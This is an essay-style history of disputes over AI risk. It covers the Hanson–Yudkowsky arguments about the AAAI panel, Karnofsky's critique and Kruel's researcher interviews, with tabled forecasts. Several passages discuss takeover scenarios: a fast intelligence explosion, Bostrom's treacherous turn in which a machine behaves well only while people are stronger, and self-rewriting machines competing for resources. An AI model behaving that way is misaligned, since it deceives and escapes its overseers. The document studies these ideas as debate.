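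Hanson asked how many of Yudkowsky's words a world-class AI expert would have to read before Yudkowsky did feel that need. Yudkowsky replied that he would take notice of an expert, whether or not the expert had read him, who drew his feedback loop for an intelligence explosion, then drew another loop and explained why it fitted the historical evidence equally well. His example was the philosopher David Chalmers, who had spoken at the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference. Chalmers had come from outside, broken the problem into parts and examined them one by one, which Yudkowsky called "modular analysis". He expected "just snap consideration and snap judgment" from most experts.

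Hanson quoted the chairs' statement that participants had reviewed earlier writings on computers that design more intelligent computers. He found it hard to imagine that they had missed the possibility that intelligence would grow faster as a system became more intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that he saw no arguments listed. He respected Horvitz but thought academics had "every status incentive to dismiss the silly". He asked why Hanson, who was usually cynical about academics' motives, was so optimistic about these ones.

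The argument turned to the rationality of disagreement, which Hanson had studied. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two ideal reasoners start from the same prior beliefs, and their current opinions are common knowledge between them, those opinions must be the same, even if the reasoners have seen different evidence. Hanson took results like this to mean that rational people should take the mere fact that others disagree with them very seriously, and asked why Yudkowsky exempted himself. Yudkowsky replied that people do not become more like ideal reasoners by imitating the way ideal reasoners agree. He added that the theorem's conditions were nowhere near being met, because the panel's members did not know his arguments or take him seriously. He thought another person's opinion should generally worry him only if that person knew something he did not, or knew at least as much as he did.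 He saw no sign of this in "eminent scientists from outside the field that I work in", and wanted them to show him their reasons.

Hanson replied sharply that Yudkowsky had not written up his key arguments in a compact form, in standard terminology, for standard journals. Nor had he contacted any of the panel's members to ask for their reasons, so Horvitz would have to "show up" before Yudkowsky would listen to him. To Hanson this looked like a contest over status. Yudkowsky would not go to the researchers because that would admit that they ranked above him, and they would never come to him because they did rank above him by ordinary measures. "So you ensure there will be no conversation", Hanson wrote. He thought this let Yudkowsky go on saying that he had no need to consider their opinions.

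Yudkowsky called this "slightly silly". He did not expect the researchers to pay him any attention. If Horvitz came with questions, Yudkowsky would send him the chapter on AI as a global risk, then take whatever time he needed to collect and summarise his blog posts. But he had not tried to get the attention of senior AI researchers, because he thought it would take "a HUGE amount of effort" and would probably fail even then.

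Neither of them changed his position much after that. Hanson thought it almost certain that leading AI researchers knew something about the future of AI that Yudkowsky did not, and considered it "hubris of the first order" to call them outsiders. Yudkowsky granted that Daphne Koller, a machine learning researcher at Stanford, knew more than he did about the future of the models she worked on, but did not see what followed from that. When Hanson suggested that the experts had given Yudkowsky's arguments as much attention as they thought the arguments deserved, Yudkowsky replied that they had "no idea" he existed.

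Hanson closed by asking how the dispute would look to an intelligent outsider who could see only each side's credentials and effort. He suggested that such a person might well trust Yudkowsky's conclusions far less than Yudkowsky did. If so, Hanson argued, Yudkowsky must believe his arguments were more persuasive than they appeared from outside, and he ought to ask why others had seen so few signs of this.

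### Discounting experts who have not read the argument

Hanson started from a weak position. He had asked about experts who had considered Yudkowsky's arguments but would not name one, and he was guessing at what the panel's members had read.

One commenter also pointed out that Hanson himself discounted experts on cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Hanson and Yudkowsky both favoured it, and most biologists did not. The commenter thought that most of those biologists had never given cryonics much thought, and that most AI researchers' "disagreement" with Yudkowsky was of the same kind. Hanson agreed that cryonics was a good case to analyse, but said that contrarians were only sometimes right, and that the question was how an observer, or a contrarian with doubts, could tell when they were.

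An expert's opinion is good evidence when the expert has used relevant knowledge to reach it. AI researchers knew a great deal about how hard it was to make a machine see, plan or understand a sentence. That knowledge was directly relevant to whether human-level AI was possible soon, so even their quick judgments on this deserved some weight. It was much less relevant to whether a very capable machine would have dangerous goals, a question few of them had studied. Yudkowsky had good reason to discount their opinions on goals, but he discounted everything they might say about an intelligence explosion just as heavily.

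Yudkowsky did describe his belief that others were making snap judgments as provisional, and said he would drop it as soon as he saw an actual analysis. He also applied it to enthusiasts who expected superintelligence soon and thought it would do no wrong. He wrote that people in this field talked complete nonsense by default, as he had in his own first years, so everyone had to show their work. This is a fair rule, but he also had to look for evidence that might change his mind, and he had left the interim report to colleagues even though it was only a few pages long.

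Yudkowsky could easily have found Fortnow's blog post from that summer, which included McAllester's prediction of an AI chain reaction. The prediction counts against Yudkowsky's assumption that the panel's members had not thought about the subject. It also counts against Hanson's use of the panel, because McAllester, one of its leaders, accepted much of what Hanson was citing the panel to dispute.

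It is hard to say whether Hanson or Yudkowsky had the better explanation for the silence, since protecting his status and expecting no reply would each have kept Yudkowsky from writing to the panel. He told Hanson that thinking about the experts' opinions felt like "worrying that my status isn't high enough to do work", which slightly supports Hanson's reading. However, he had already made his case in a chapter of an academic book, where the panel's members could have found it. Hanson's complaint about journals was accurate but left out that chapter.

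A commenter called mormon2 made the more practical objection that no academic would read through so many blog posts. He wrote that the Singularity Institute would need academics because it had neither the people nor the money to build a Friendly AI by itself, and could not even afford the hardware. Yudkowsky answered in one line: "And so the utter difference of working assumptions is revealed." He apparently thought that a small group with the right theory might succeed without much help from academics, which would explain why winning them over was not a priority. Another member, komponisto, thought that making academics aware of the arguments was more Vassar's job than Yudkowsky's.

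Yudkowsky's theory implied that AI researchers might one day build something that killed everyone, so it mattered a great deal whether they understood it. Most people with an unpopular theory can wait for their critics to come to them, but he had a responsibility to explain his argument in a form that a busy scientist could read, and at least to write to the panel and ask for its reasons. His chapter partly did the first. In the thread, he did not say that anyone had written to the panel.

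### How other members explained the panel

Steve Rayhawk, another member, replied to Yudkowsky's remark about snap judgments with several dozen questions. He thought that even if the panel's members had judged hastily, someone could still work out the causes. He asked which ideas about machine planning they had in mind, and how many of them had thought carefully about when practical systems might be able to make more abstract plans. He also asked what false claims people had made about AI in the past, what rules academics might have learned for protecting their reputations from such claims, and whether those rules depended on the content of a claim or on the kind of person making it.

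Public fear of an intelligence explosion could cost AI researchers their funding, and Rayhawk also wondered whether this had affected the order in which arguments occurred to the panel members. He asked whether, if a minority of them had found the intelligence explosion plausible, this would have been known when the report was written, and whether the report would have mentioned it. McAllester's opinion made this a good question to ask.

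Rayhawk's list is more careful than most of what LessWrong members wrote about the panel, and it includes the possibility that the researchers might have learned their caution from AI's history of broken promises. But nearly all of it is about how they could have gone wrong, with little about whether they might have had good technical reasons for doubt. Only the panel's members could answer many of the questions. Joshua Fox wrote that it must be possible to talk to at least some of them, in public or in private, but Yudkowsky and Hanson did not take up the suggestion in their exchange.

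Others looked for a motive. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, suggested that the academics were protecting their funding from people who linked their field to the end of the world. He also suspected the Singularity Institute of spreading fear to attract donations. Vassar replied by asking how many people Tyler thought were getting rich, or even middle class, from worrying about AGI. Explanations by motive were popular on both sides, partly because people could make them without asking the other side anything. Horvitz had used one when he compared the enthusiasm for superintelligence to religion.

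About twenty people joined this part of the thread, some with a single line, and none identified themselves as a member of the panel. The comments are good evidence of what Yudkowsky and Vassar thought, because both wrote quickly and to people they knew, but poor evidence of what AI risk thinkers in general thought. Bostrom, for example, is mentioned in the exchange but didn't take part. The votes give a rough idea of what silent readers thought. In the stored copy of the thread, Hanson's closing comment has a score of 8 and Yudkowsky's "slightly silly" reply has 7, so readers rated Yudkowsky's chief critic about as highly as Yudkowsky himself.

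Few members seem to have remembered this for long. In May 2010 a member posted the panel's conclusions on LessWrong as news, after finding them through Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. "Don't know how we missed this when it happened", the member wrote, adding that the AAAI seemed to have published nothing to justify its position. But Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about the report there six months earlier, deep in a thread of several hundred comments.

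Some members imagined how AI researchers might see them. One guessed that the AAAI saw the Singularity Institute as "a bunch of amateur upstarts" spreading fear about everyone else's work. The same commenter quoted a complaint by Eray Ozkural, an AGI researcher, that the institute was endangering his funding by making AGI code look like a nuclear warhead.

### Yudkowsky's posts about AI researchers

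Yudkowsky's low expectations predated the panel's report. In September 2008 he published *Above-Average AI Scientists*, which begins with a man who was eager to work on Friendly AI. The man thought that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry was not intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would struggle to find any help. Yudkowsky had trouble explaining to the man that he "didn't have a hope". He wrote that people find it hard to distinguish levels of ability above their own. He also described meeting the head of a corporate AGI project who turned out to be a creationist, and concluded that nobody had to pass any test before starting such a project.

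The post is harsh, mainly toward the small community of AGI researchers. Yudkowsky thought more highly of some mainstream scientists, including Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and co-author of the standard textbook. When LessWrong later reposted the essay, in *[SEQ RERUN] Above-Average AI Scientists*, a commenter took it to mean that current researchers were a poor guide to how well future ones would understand Friendly AI, because a breakthrough might suddenly fill the field with "Norvig-class minds" who were not yet working on AGI.

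In "Selling Nonapples", a post from November 2008, Yudkowsky criticised the technical ideas of Rodney Brooks, a famous researcher who had built robots out of many simple reflexes, with no central plan and no internal model of the world. Yudkowsky argued that rejecting central planning does not tell an engineer what to build instead, much as deciding to stop selling apples is not a business plan. He preferred the work of Sebastian Thrun, whose robot car had used probability theory to cross a desert, and who later joined the AAAI panel. In the 2009 thread Yudkowsky also said that Koller's methods were on his short list of things to study next. So he followed at least some mainstream research and admired parts of it, but did not think the researchers' skill carried over to questions about superintelligence.

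Vassar thought even fewer people could contribute. "Almost no-one can do FAI [Friendly AI]", he wrote in the Q&A thread, and he believed few people could even recognise the necessary talent. Another member countered that Friendly AI was not yet a field, so any good mathematician who understood the problem could contribute as well as anyone, and experts in existing sciences could work out how the problem connected to their fields. Vassar replied by inviting the member to visit the institute. If the member was right, the institute was turning away the kind of people it needed, and academic computer science had plenty of them.

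### The debate of June 2011

Hanson used the panel's report against Yudkowsky again in June 2011, when the two debated before an audience at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky defended the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had, and Hanson opposed it. Hanson gave the motion in a blog post, which LessWrong members discussed under the title *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011). MIRI published the transcript in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

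Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether a single team could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements, which spread between firms as people change jobs, publish and trade. A team working alone would lose that help, so it would need some other enormous advantage to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied with the example of human evolution. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot compete with one human. If intelligence has more thresholds like the one between chimpanzees and humans, one project could cross the next while its rivals were still just below it. Hanson granted that this could happen if engineers learned to copy a human brain into a computer, because an almost correct copy would be useless, while the first team to make a correct one could run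 many of them if computing was cheap. He thought computing was unlikely to be cheap by then, and he knew of no comparable threshold for AI in general.

Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher for nine years, said older people in the field had learned that new architectures kept turning out to be old ones under different names. He also described Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat had written to modify itself, which improved for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that Eurisko did not know enough, and set about building Cyc, a huge store of everyday knowledge. Yudkowsky objected that Cyc had not taken off either, after years of adding knowledge, and that this counted against Lenat's diagnosis. Hanson had given the kind of argument that Yudkowsky had asked for in 2009, a researcher's reason for doubt supported by an actual case, and Yudkowsky answered it on its merits.

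Hanson then said that senior AI researchers had something close to a consensus that such a takeoff was very unlikely. Yudkowsky said he would like to see the poll, since he could name researchers who took the opposite view. Hanson cited the AAAI panel's white paper. Neither could at first remember whose panel it was; Hanson suggested Norvig, and Yudkowsky correctly suggested Horvitz. Hanson moved on to something Norvig had recently said about linguistics, and a member of the audience changed the subject.

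This was about eighteen months after the exchange on LessWrong, and neither man had much to add about the panel. Yudkowsky's request for a poll was reasonable, because 25 people chosen by the AAAI's president are not a representative sample of the field. Hanson could have found better support in Markoff's newspaper story, which reported that the scientists had discounted "highly centralized superintelligences". That was much closer to the motion than anything in the chairs' summary.

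Elsewhere in the debate, Yudkowsky was blunter about the profession than he had been in 2009. He said governments had made so little progress in AI because their money went to the most senior people, who had often become senior by "having failed to build it for the longest period of time". He added at once that this was not true of everyone, and that he had met smart senior people in AI. An audience member suggested that researchers usually release partial results. Yudkowsky replied that the Singularity Institute planned to "keep all of our most important insights private" and hoped that everyone else would publish. The audience laughed. He was talking about methods for building AI, so this does not contradict his demand that critics show their reasons, but secrecy would have made it harder for researchers to judge the institute's technical work.

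The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. Hanson gave this little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such debates. The total fell by 20 votes, and one LessWrong commenter, citing the recording, attributed the drop to more people being undecided. Another noticed that Hanson often summarised Yudkowsky's argument fairly before answering it, while Yudkowsky seemed to answer without summarising Hanson's. A third dismissed the panel's paper as more likely "a tussle over funding", much as Tyler had in 2009.

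### Conversations and criticism

The AI risk thinkers did talk to some researchers. Yudkowsky told Hanson in 2009 that he had spoken "a bit" with Norvig, who was mostly interested in which goals a Friendly AI should have. As far as he could recall, they had not discussed a hard takeoff. Later in the thread he remembered two more people who knew his arguments, Steve Omohundro and Peter Cheeseman, an AI researcher who had worked at NASA. He said Cheeseman had thought it obvious that AI would improve itself explosively, but needed a long conversation to appreciate how fast this could happen, which was the point Hanson disputed. Only Yudkowsky's account is on record, but it suggests that conversations he thought hardly worth pursuing could change a researcher's mind.

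The fullest criticism on LessWrong was Karnofsky's 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He published it only there because he believed everyone who would be interested would see it. He had read and enjoyed most of Yudkowsky's long series of posts on rationality, but he recommended that donors not support the institute.

Karnofsky also objected to the plan to prove an AI safe before switching it on. Even if the institute built a superintelligence with goals it believed to be Friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He noted that cryptographers still found mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice.

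He also thought the institute had ignored a safer design, which he called a tool. An agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, who decides what to do. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and nothing in its design would lead it to trick the driver into taking that route. Nearly all existing software worked this way, so Karnofsky expected advanced AI to do so too. When supporters referred him to Omohundro's paper on AI drives, he found that it defined an AI as a system that has goals and acts to achieve them, which was the assumption he doubted.

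Yudkowsky had discussed a similar idea in 2008. He argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide what to learn and how to think. Karnofsky replied in 2012 that a tool could work with the data it already had and recommend collecting more when that would help. Shane Legg, an AGI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, had commented on Yudkowsky's post. Karnofsky noted that Legg seemed to have had something like a tool in mind, and that the discussion had ended without a resolution.

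Karnofsky's complaint about the institute's attitude was similar to Hanson's. He wrote that when others rejected its arguments, the institute often seemed to conclude that they had "inferior general rationality" instead of sharpening or re-examining the arguments. It also seemed to him to put little priority on engaging with critics. He had not met Yudkowsky and based these judgments on what the institute and its supporters had written.

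Muehlhauser replied to the draft that each complaint was either correct or not yet clearly answered. In particular, he accepted the criticism of the institute's past competence, and he listed the point about tools among those the institute had yet to answer. He did not grant that Karnofsky was right about AI, but he admitted, as Hanson had said in 2009, that the institute had not set out its case in a form a critic could assess. Karnofsky counted the admission in the institute's favour, and by September 2012 both Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had published replies. Their response shows that they could take criticism, but Karnofsky was a charity evaluator whose recommendation could bring them money, and AI researchers had no such influence over them.

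Karnofsky kept talking to them, and in October 2013 he brought two scientists, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, to a meeting with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. Steinhardt was a doctoral student in machine learning at Stanford, and Amodei, then a biophysicist there, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Both organisations put the discussion online. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is the transcript. Karnofsky began by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy. "But I don't really know what you guys are doing or why", he told Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky.

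## AI researchers' answers to emailed questions, 2011–2013

When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2009 about what the AAAI panel's members believed, neither said he had asked them. In 2011, another LessWrong member, Alexander Kruel (who posted as XiXiDu), began emailing AI researchers a list of questions about the future and dangers of AI and publishing their replies. He continued until 2013, according to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020).

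Kruel held no position at the Singularity Institute and was not a convinced follower of Yudkowsky. He told other members that he had read perhaps 30 of Yudkowsky's posts and found no flaws in them, but felt that there were "huge flaws". He could not tell whether Yudkowsky knew what he was talking about, so he wanted to hear from people who worked on AI. The institute gave him some help. It saw what his emails looked like and advised him when a researcher's reply needed an answer. In September 2011 Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, asked for people to help Kruel interview more researchers in *Useful Things Volunteers Can Do Right Now*.

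### The questions

Kruel's email explained that he was neither a journalist nor an academic, and that he was conducting an informal interview for a community blog. It also listed the people who had already answered. The first version of the questions was short. In June 2011, XiXiDu (2011), in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, published answers to five questions, none of which asked when human-level AI would arrive. For later respondents he expanded the list to eight:

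1. By what year would there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence, if no catastrophe halted progress?
2. How likely was human extinction as a result of "badly done" AI?
3. How likely was a human-level AGI to modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours, within days, or in less than five years?
4. Was it important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, and how much more money did this need?
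5. Did the risks from AI outweigh other risks of extinction, such as those from nanotechnology?
6. How did awareness of the risks compare with the ideal level?
7. Was there any milestone that would mean human-level AI was less than five years away?
8. Was the researcher familiar with AIXI and similar theories of ideal AI?

Some of the questions were poorly worded. Kruel defined "badly done" AI as a self-modifying AGI that was "not provably non-dangerous". Nobody knew how to prove that an AGI was non-dangerous, so the definition covered almost any AGI likely to be built, while the phrase "badly done" suggested a botched one. A researcher could give very different probabilities depending on which meaning they had in mind. The possible answers to the question about money were less, no more, little more, much more and vastly more. One commenter found this range "a bit... loaded", since only one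 option was a reduction.

Kruel revised the questions as LessWrong members criticised them. The last version, in *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, replaced "human-level" intelligence with AI that is as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, "or better, perhaps unevenly". It limited the question about extinction to the next 100 years and put it last. It also asked how important it was to research the risks, and no longer asked about provable friendliness. These changes made the questions clearer, but also meant that people who replied at different times answered different questions.

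An editor of LessWrong's wiki called the series "unreflective, poorly thought-out". A later edit removed the phrase, with a note that Kruel had asked members to refine the questions before he began and that they could suggest improvements at any time.

### Who replied and who did not

Kruel wrote first to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who never replied. By June 2011 most of the others he had written to had not replied either, and a few had asked him not to publish their replies. He later said that he was writing to "every single computer scientist, AI and machine learning researcher", a group he put at many hundreds. He did not publish a count of the emails he sent, so the response rate is unknown.

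He did publish some of the refusals without names, and they show that people did not always decline out of contempt. One person was a roboticist and "not a futurist". Another worked for a company that prohibited such interviews. A third supported asking well-informed experts for probabilities, but did not feel informed enough to comment publicly, adding, "Of course in private in a bar I may be more forthcoming!" A fourth would have needed to write a little essay in answer to each question, and thought the idea of a "provably friendly" system was meaningless. Yudkowsky had expected snap judgments from most experts, but several of these people declined because they did not want to make one. Another researcher was dismissive, and regarded speculation about AI as a waste of time until someone comparable to Newton or Einstein made a conceptual breakthrough.

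Thirty-seven people answered, according to *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Twenty of them gave a complete set of dates for human-level AI. The median dates were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. These medians cannot be taken as the opinion of AI researchers in general, because Kruel had no defined group to draw from and his respondents chose themselves. They included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier. AI Impacts classed 27 respondents who had made usable predictions, 10 of them as AGI researchers and 13 as other AI researchers. AGI researchers were a tiny part of the field, so the series heavily over-represented them.

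This probably made the medians earlier. Carl Shulman, who had written the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper with Yudkowsky, commented on an earlier survey of people at an AGI conference. Their predictions clustered in the next few decades, the length of their own careers, with far fewer after that. After talking with some of them, he suspected they were partly saying that their own approach had a good chance of success, and that if they failed, nobody else would succeed for a long time.

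The answers were not independent either. Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories had read the earlier interviews before he answered, and Peter Bentley of University College London wrote that he agreed with an earlier respondent, Pat Hayes. A survey of a defined group would better show how common an opinion was. Kruel's series is more useful as a record of researchers' reasons.

### The answers compared

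The table compares ten respondents. The last two, Shane Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber, were trying to build AGI. The other eight worked in more established areas of AI and computer science.

| Researcher | Human-level AI (10% / 50% / 90%) | Superhuman AI soon afterwards | Extinction from badly done AI | Safety work before AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson, Stanford | 2030 / 2050 / 2100, for about 80% of jobs | 5% in hours, 50% in days, 90% in under five years | 0.01% this century | A little more now, much more later |
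| Michael Littman, Rutgers | 2050 / 2062 / 2112 | "Epsilon" in hours or days, 1% in under five years | "Epsilon" | No, because proof is impossible |
| Brandon Rohrer, Sandia | 2032 / 2052 / 2072 | Under 1% | Under 1% | No more than now |
| Tim Finin, Maryland | 20 / 100 / 200 years away | 0.0001 in hours or days, 0.01 in under five years | 0.001 | No |
| Pat Hayes, Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Not answerable | Zero | Zero | No |
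| Peter Bentley, University College London | Depends on the definition | "It won't happen" | Extremely unlikely that AI takes over | Intelligent machines would be friendly anyway |
| Hector Levesque, Toronto | No idea | Good chance | Low | Watch for risks, as with any technology |
| David Plaisted, North Carolina | No idea | A "far out possibility" | Less likely than nuclear or biological disaster | Yes |
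| Shane Legg, DeepMind | 2018 / 2028 / 2050 | Could be very fast or impossible | Maybe 5%, maybe 50%, within about a year of human-level AI | Much more money, but hard to do in advance |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, IDSIA (Switzerland) | Not asked | High in the next few decades | "Low for the next few months" | Attempts at a guarantee "seem doomed" |

Mathematicians use "epsilon" for a quantity that can be as small as you like. All four mainstream researchers who gave dates put even odds at 2050 or later, well after the series' median of 2035.

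Nilsson's numbers are the most surprising. He was one of AI's founding researchers and had proposed an "employment test" based on how many human jobs machines can do. He gave a 50% chance that by 2050 machines could do about 80% of jobs at least as well as people, and a 90% chance that superhuman machines would follow within five years. Together, these imply a 45% chance of superhuman machines by 2055. But he put the chance of human extinction this century at only one in 10,000, so he must have thought that superhuman machines, once they existed, had at most about a one in 4,500 chance of wiping people out before 2100.

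He did not explain this, and he warned that his answers might be hasty. One possible reason is that he used the employment test to measure superhuman intelligence too. Machines could do most jobs extremely well without any of them having plans of its own for the world. A LessWrong commenter similarly suggested that research aimed at automating production would lead to office-supply robots that fill orders for paperclips without trying to make as many as possible.

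Nilsson knew the argument for danger. He recommended an article by Omohundro to Kruel, thought researchers were less aware of the risks than they should be, and wanted work on safety to grow as AGI came closer. He also called LessWrong's goals "extremely important", though he thought that mostly "the already converted" read such blogs. He thought extinction was far less likely than the AI risk thinkers did, but he largely agreed with them about what to do.

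The answers in Kruel's series ranged from Hayes's zero to the certainty of Michael Dyer, another academic, that humans would lose their dominance. Dyer thought people would avoid extinction only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them around.

### The reasons behind the numbers

#### What "human-level" means

Hayes refused to give a date for human-level AI because he thought the phrase was meaningless. He wrote that intelligence is too complex to measure "like sea level" on a single scale. Machines were already superhuman at calculation and far below people at other things. He expected self-driving cars to drive much better than people without resembling them in any other way. If "human-level" meant an accurate copy of a human personality, he thought engineers would never build one, because it would be nearly impossible and nobody needed it.

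Hayes was right that the phrase was vague, and Legg, who feared AI, said so too. But the argument for danger doesn't require a machine that matches people at everything. A machine that was poor at conversation could still be dangerous if it was very good at science, engineering and planning. Kruel later asked about uneven abilities in particular fields instead, and Hayes's objection did not apply to that version of the question. Nilsson had avoided the same problem by substituting a question he could answer.

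#### Whether a machine could rapidly improve itself

Littman argued against a hard takeoff. He worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and had been in academic AI for almost 25 years. He did not think that intelligence could be "turbocharged by introspection, even superhuman introspection", because he believed it grows when a person or machine tries things in the world and sees what works. He thought a machine could use an internal model to find excellent solutions, but would still have to test them in the world because any such model is an approximation. He gave a slightly higher probability, 1%, to an improvement taking up to five years, because that at least left time for "some experimentation".

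If Littman was right, a machine that thought a million times faster than a person, as Yudkowsky imagined, would not automatically learn fast, because it would still have to wait for a chemical reaction to finish or a crop to grow. The objection is weaker for the kind of improvement that the AI risk thinkers emphasised, because a program can often test a better learning algorithm inside a computer. Littman's argument also does not explain why five years of experiments would almost certainly be too few. One LessWrong commenter found that answer the most surprising, since such a machine would have its own blueprint and more computing power than any person.

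Another commenter answered that a dangerous machine would only need to be good at physics and engineering. With enough computing power, it might work out the laws of physics from very little data, and some engineering problems, such as how proteins fold, were already defined well enough to solve by calculation. A third pointed out that Legg had published a mathematical result similar in spirit to Littman's argument, showing that very powerful prediction algorithms exist but that nobody can discover them by mathematics alone. The disagreement about experiment and calculation was not simply between AI researchers and AI risk thinkers.

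Hayes wrote that nobody had ever demonstrated self-modification in any useful sense. He argued that a learning program remains the same program after it has learned something, just as people become "more informed, but not more intelligent". This was a fair description of the learning programs of the time, but it does not rule out that an AI able to do research could write a better learning program.

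One anonymous respondent thought that human-level AI would not quickly lead to superhuman AI, because many people of human-level intelligence had worked on AI for a long time without yet producing the equivalent of a single person. Legg suspected that the people who understood the first human-level AGI would raise it well above human level themselves, and that it would begin improving itself only afterwards. He said that nobody knew how fast it would improve from there, and that even the best algorithms might gain less and less from extra computing power.

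Levesque is the clearest example of a mainstream researcher who accepted rapid self-improvement but was not worried about it. He thought it had a good chance of happening, since a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to learn what people know faster than people do. But he rated extinction from AI as unlikely compared with other causes, such as disease or climate change, and argued that if people could survive all of those, surviving AI would be comparatively easy. That does not follow, because learning to stop epidemics would not teach a society how to control a machine cleverer than itself.

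#### Whether such a machine would do harm

Hayes also denied that a superintelligent machine would have any feelings towards people, or any lust for power unless someone built it in. He imagined "an unworldly boffin" who answers questions and has no desire to change the world. The point about feelings does not rebut Omohundro's argument, but the boffin resembles the tools that Karnofsky described in 2012, an idea that LessWrong members took seriously.

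Bentley thought the only danger came from AI "so bad that it kills us by accident". He expected clever machines to be friendly, because people are "the ultimate in killers" and getting in their way would be stupid. But this gives a machine a reason to behave well only while people are stronger, so it does not rule out Bostrom's treacherous turn.

William Uther, another respondent, considered "Terminator" scenarios unlikely. He expected problems more like those in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water as instructed and floods the house. This resembles the AI risk thinkers' picture of a capable machine with a badly specified goal, but Uther found such problems less worrying because the machine is not trying to hurt anyone. One LessWrong commenter praised the comparison but complained that Uther seemed to think it was new to LessWrong.

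Plaisted is harder to classify. He had thought about Kruel's questions for a long time and was surprised that people were not more concerned. But he did not worry, because the unsolved problems of AI seemed so difficult, and he expected people to take precautions as machines improved. He wanted robots to have some kind of ethical system, and said people would have to understand robots well enough to be sure the robots could not get around it. The AI risk thinkers thought meeting this condition was the hardest part of the problem.

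#### Legg and Schmidhuber

Legg and Schmidhuber both took superintelligence seriously, but drew different conclusions. Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered disease. He wanted much more money for work on the risks, but thought that researchers could make only limited progress until they knew what AGI would look like. The larger obstacle was cultural, as he predicted that the study of AGI risk would remain fringe until researchers began to expect human-level AI within their own lifetimes, roughly the change Selman later described. Legg also feared that companies and governments might then "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

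He had given even odds for 2028 before the interview. Many years later, he told TIME that he had first made the prediction more than two decades earlier. He also used to bring up AGI and its risks in conversation to see how people reacted, because many of them found the subject "completely bonkers".

Schmidhuber expected rapid self-improvement partly because he thought his own work was "almost there". He had designed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can be given any goal and rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help it achieve that goal. He argued that once someone published a practical version, many people would give their machines many different goals, some of which would conflict with human ones. He predicted that the machines best at gaining resources and multiplying would prevail, and that the survivors would decide afterwards which values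 had been good.

A LessWrong commenter agreed with this reasoning but was shocked that Schmidhuber took it no further. To the commenter, the obvious conclusion was not to publish the recipe if doing so would have that result. The commenter suspected that academics found this "literally unthinkable". Schmidhuber shared most of the AI risk thinkers' argument for danger, but he only predicted the outcome, while they wanted to prevent it.

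### How LessWrong members received the answers

Members rated the interviews with AGI researchers, who shared their concern, well above those with mainstream researchers. Gyrodiot lists scores of 88 for Legg's interview and 61 for Schmidhuber's, compared with 23 for Littman's and 22 for the one that included Nilsson. But members spent more time arguing with Littman, whose interview drew 88 comments, the most of any on the site, compared with 25 for Legg's.

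Some commenters dismissed the mainstream researchers as experts in the wrong subject. One said that "narrow AI", meaning programs for particular tasks, and general AI were different fields with misleadingly similar names. Another looked at the research pages of Hayes, Rohrer and Finin and was "not very afraid of these people", implying that mainstream researchers were not good enough at the relevant work to destroy the world. The commenter did fear Legg, because Legg was brilliant, understood the danger and was still excited about technical progress towards AGI.

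One of these commenters argued that reassuring answers could even be bad news, since people who deny a threat are less likely to prevent it. Another member objected that this broke a rule of probability. If hearing that researchers are worried would raise someone's estimate of the danger, hearing that they are not worried must lower it. The first commenter replied that worried researchers would have been good news, so there was no contradiction. The reply is consistent, but it treats the researchers' confidence as a reason for more fear, which makes it hard to see what a sceptical expert could have said to reassure someone who reasoned this way. One reader of Hayes's answers, though, became less confident that an unfriendly AI would ever exist, and was glad of it.

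Steve Rayhawk, who had earlier asked dozens of questions about the AAAI panel, proposed the question about AIXI. He suspected that researchers thought self-improving AI was remote because they did not know the mathematical work on ideal learning machines. If so, their ignorance would "explain away" their opinion. He also hoped the question would slow down people who thought of AI only as more refined versions of existing machine learning programs, but acknowledged that it might influence the other answers. Another commenter thought it would work as a password, showing the researchers that Kruel belonged to their group, and suggested putting it first. A third warned that it would do the opposite because even open-minded machine learning researchers found AIXI silly.

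Hayes's answer counted against Rayhawk's theory. Hayes knew the work and considered it part of the background of computer science, but not "directly relevant to actual AI practice", and he did not expect it to lead to any great leap. He had also read the comments about narrow and general AI. He wrote that general AI had "not yet actually achieved anything", and he suspected that people had invented the field out of frustration that most experts did not believe the "more hysterical" predictions. He was explaining his critics' opinions by their motives, as some of them had explained researchers' opinions. Legg and Schmidhuber fit Rayhawk's theory better, but people who already expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose that kind of mathematics.

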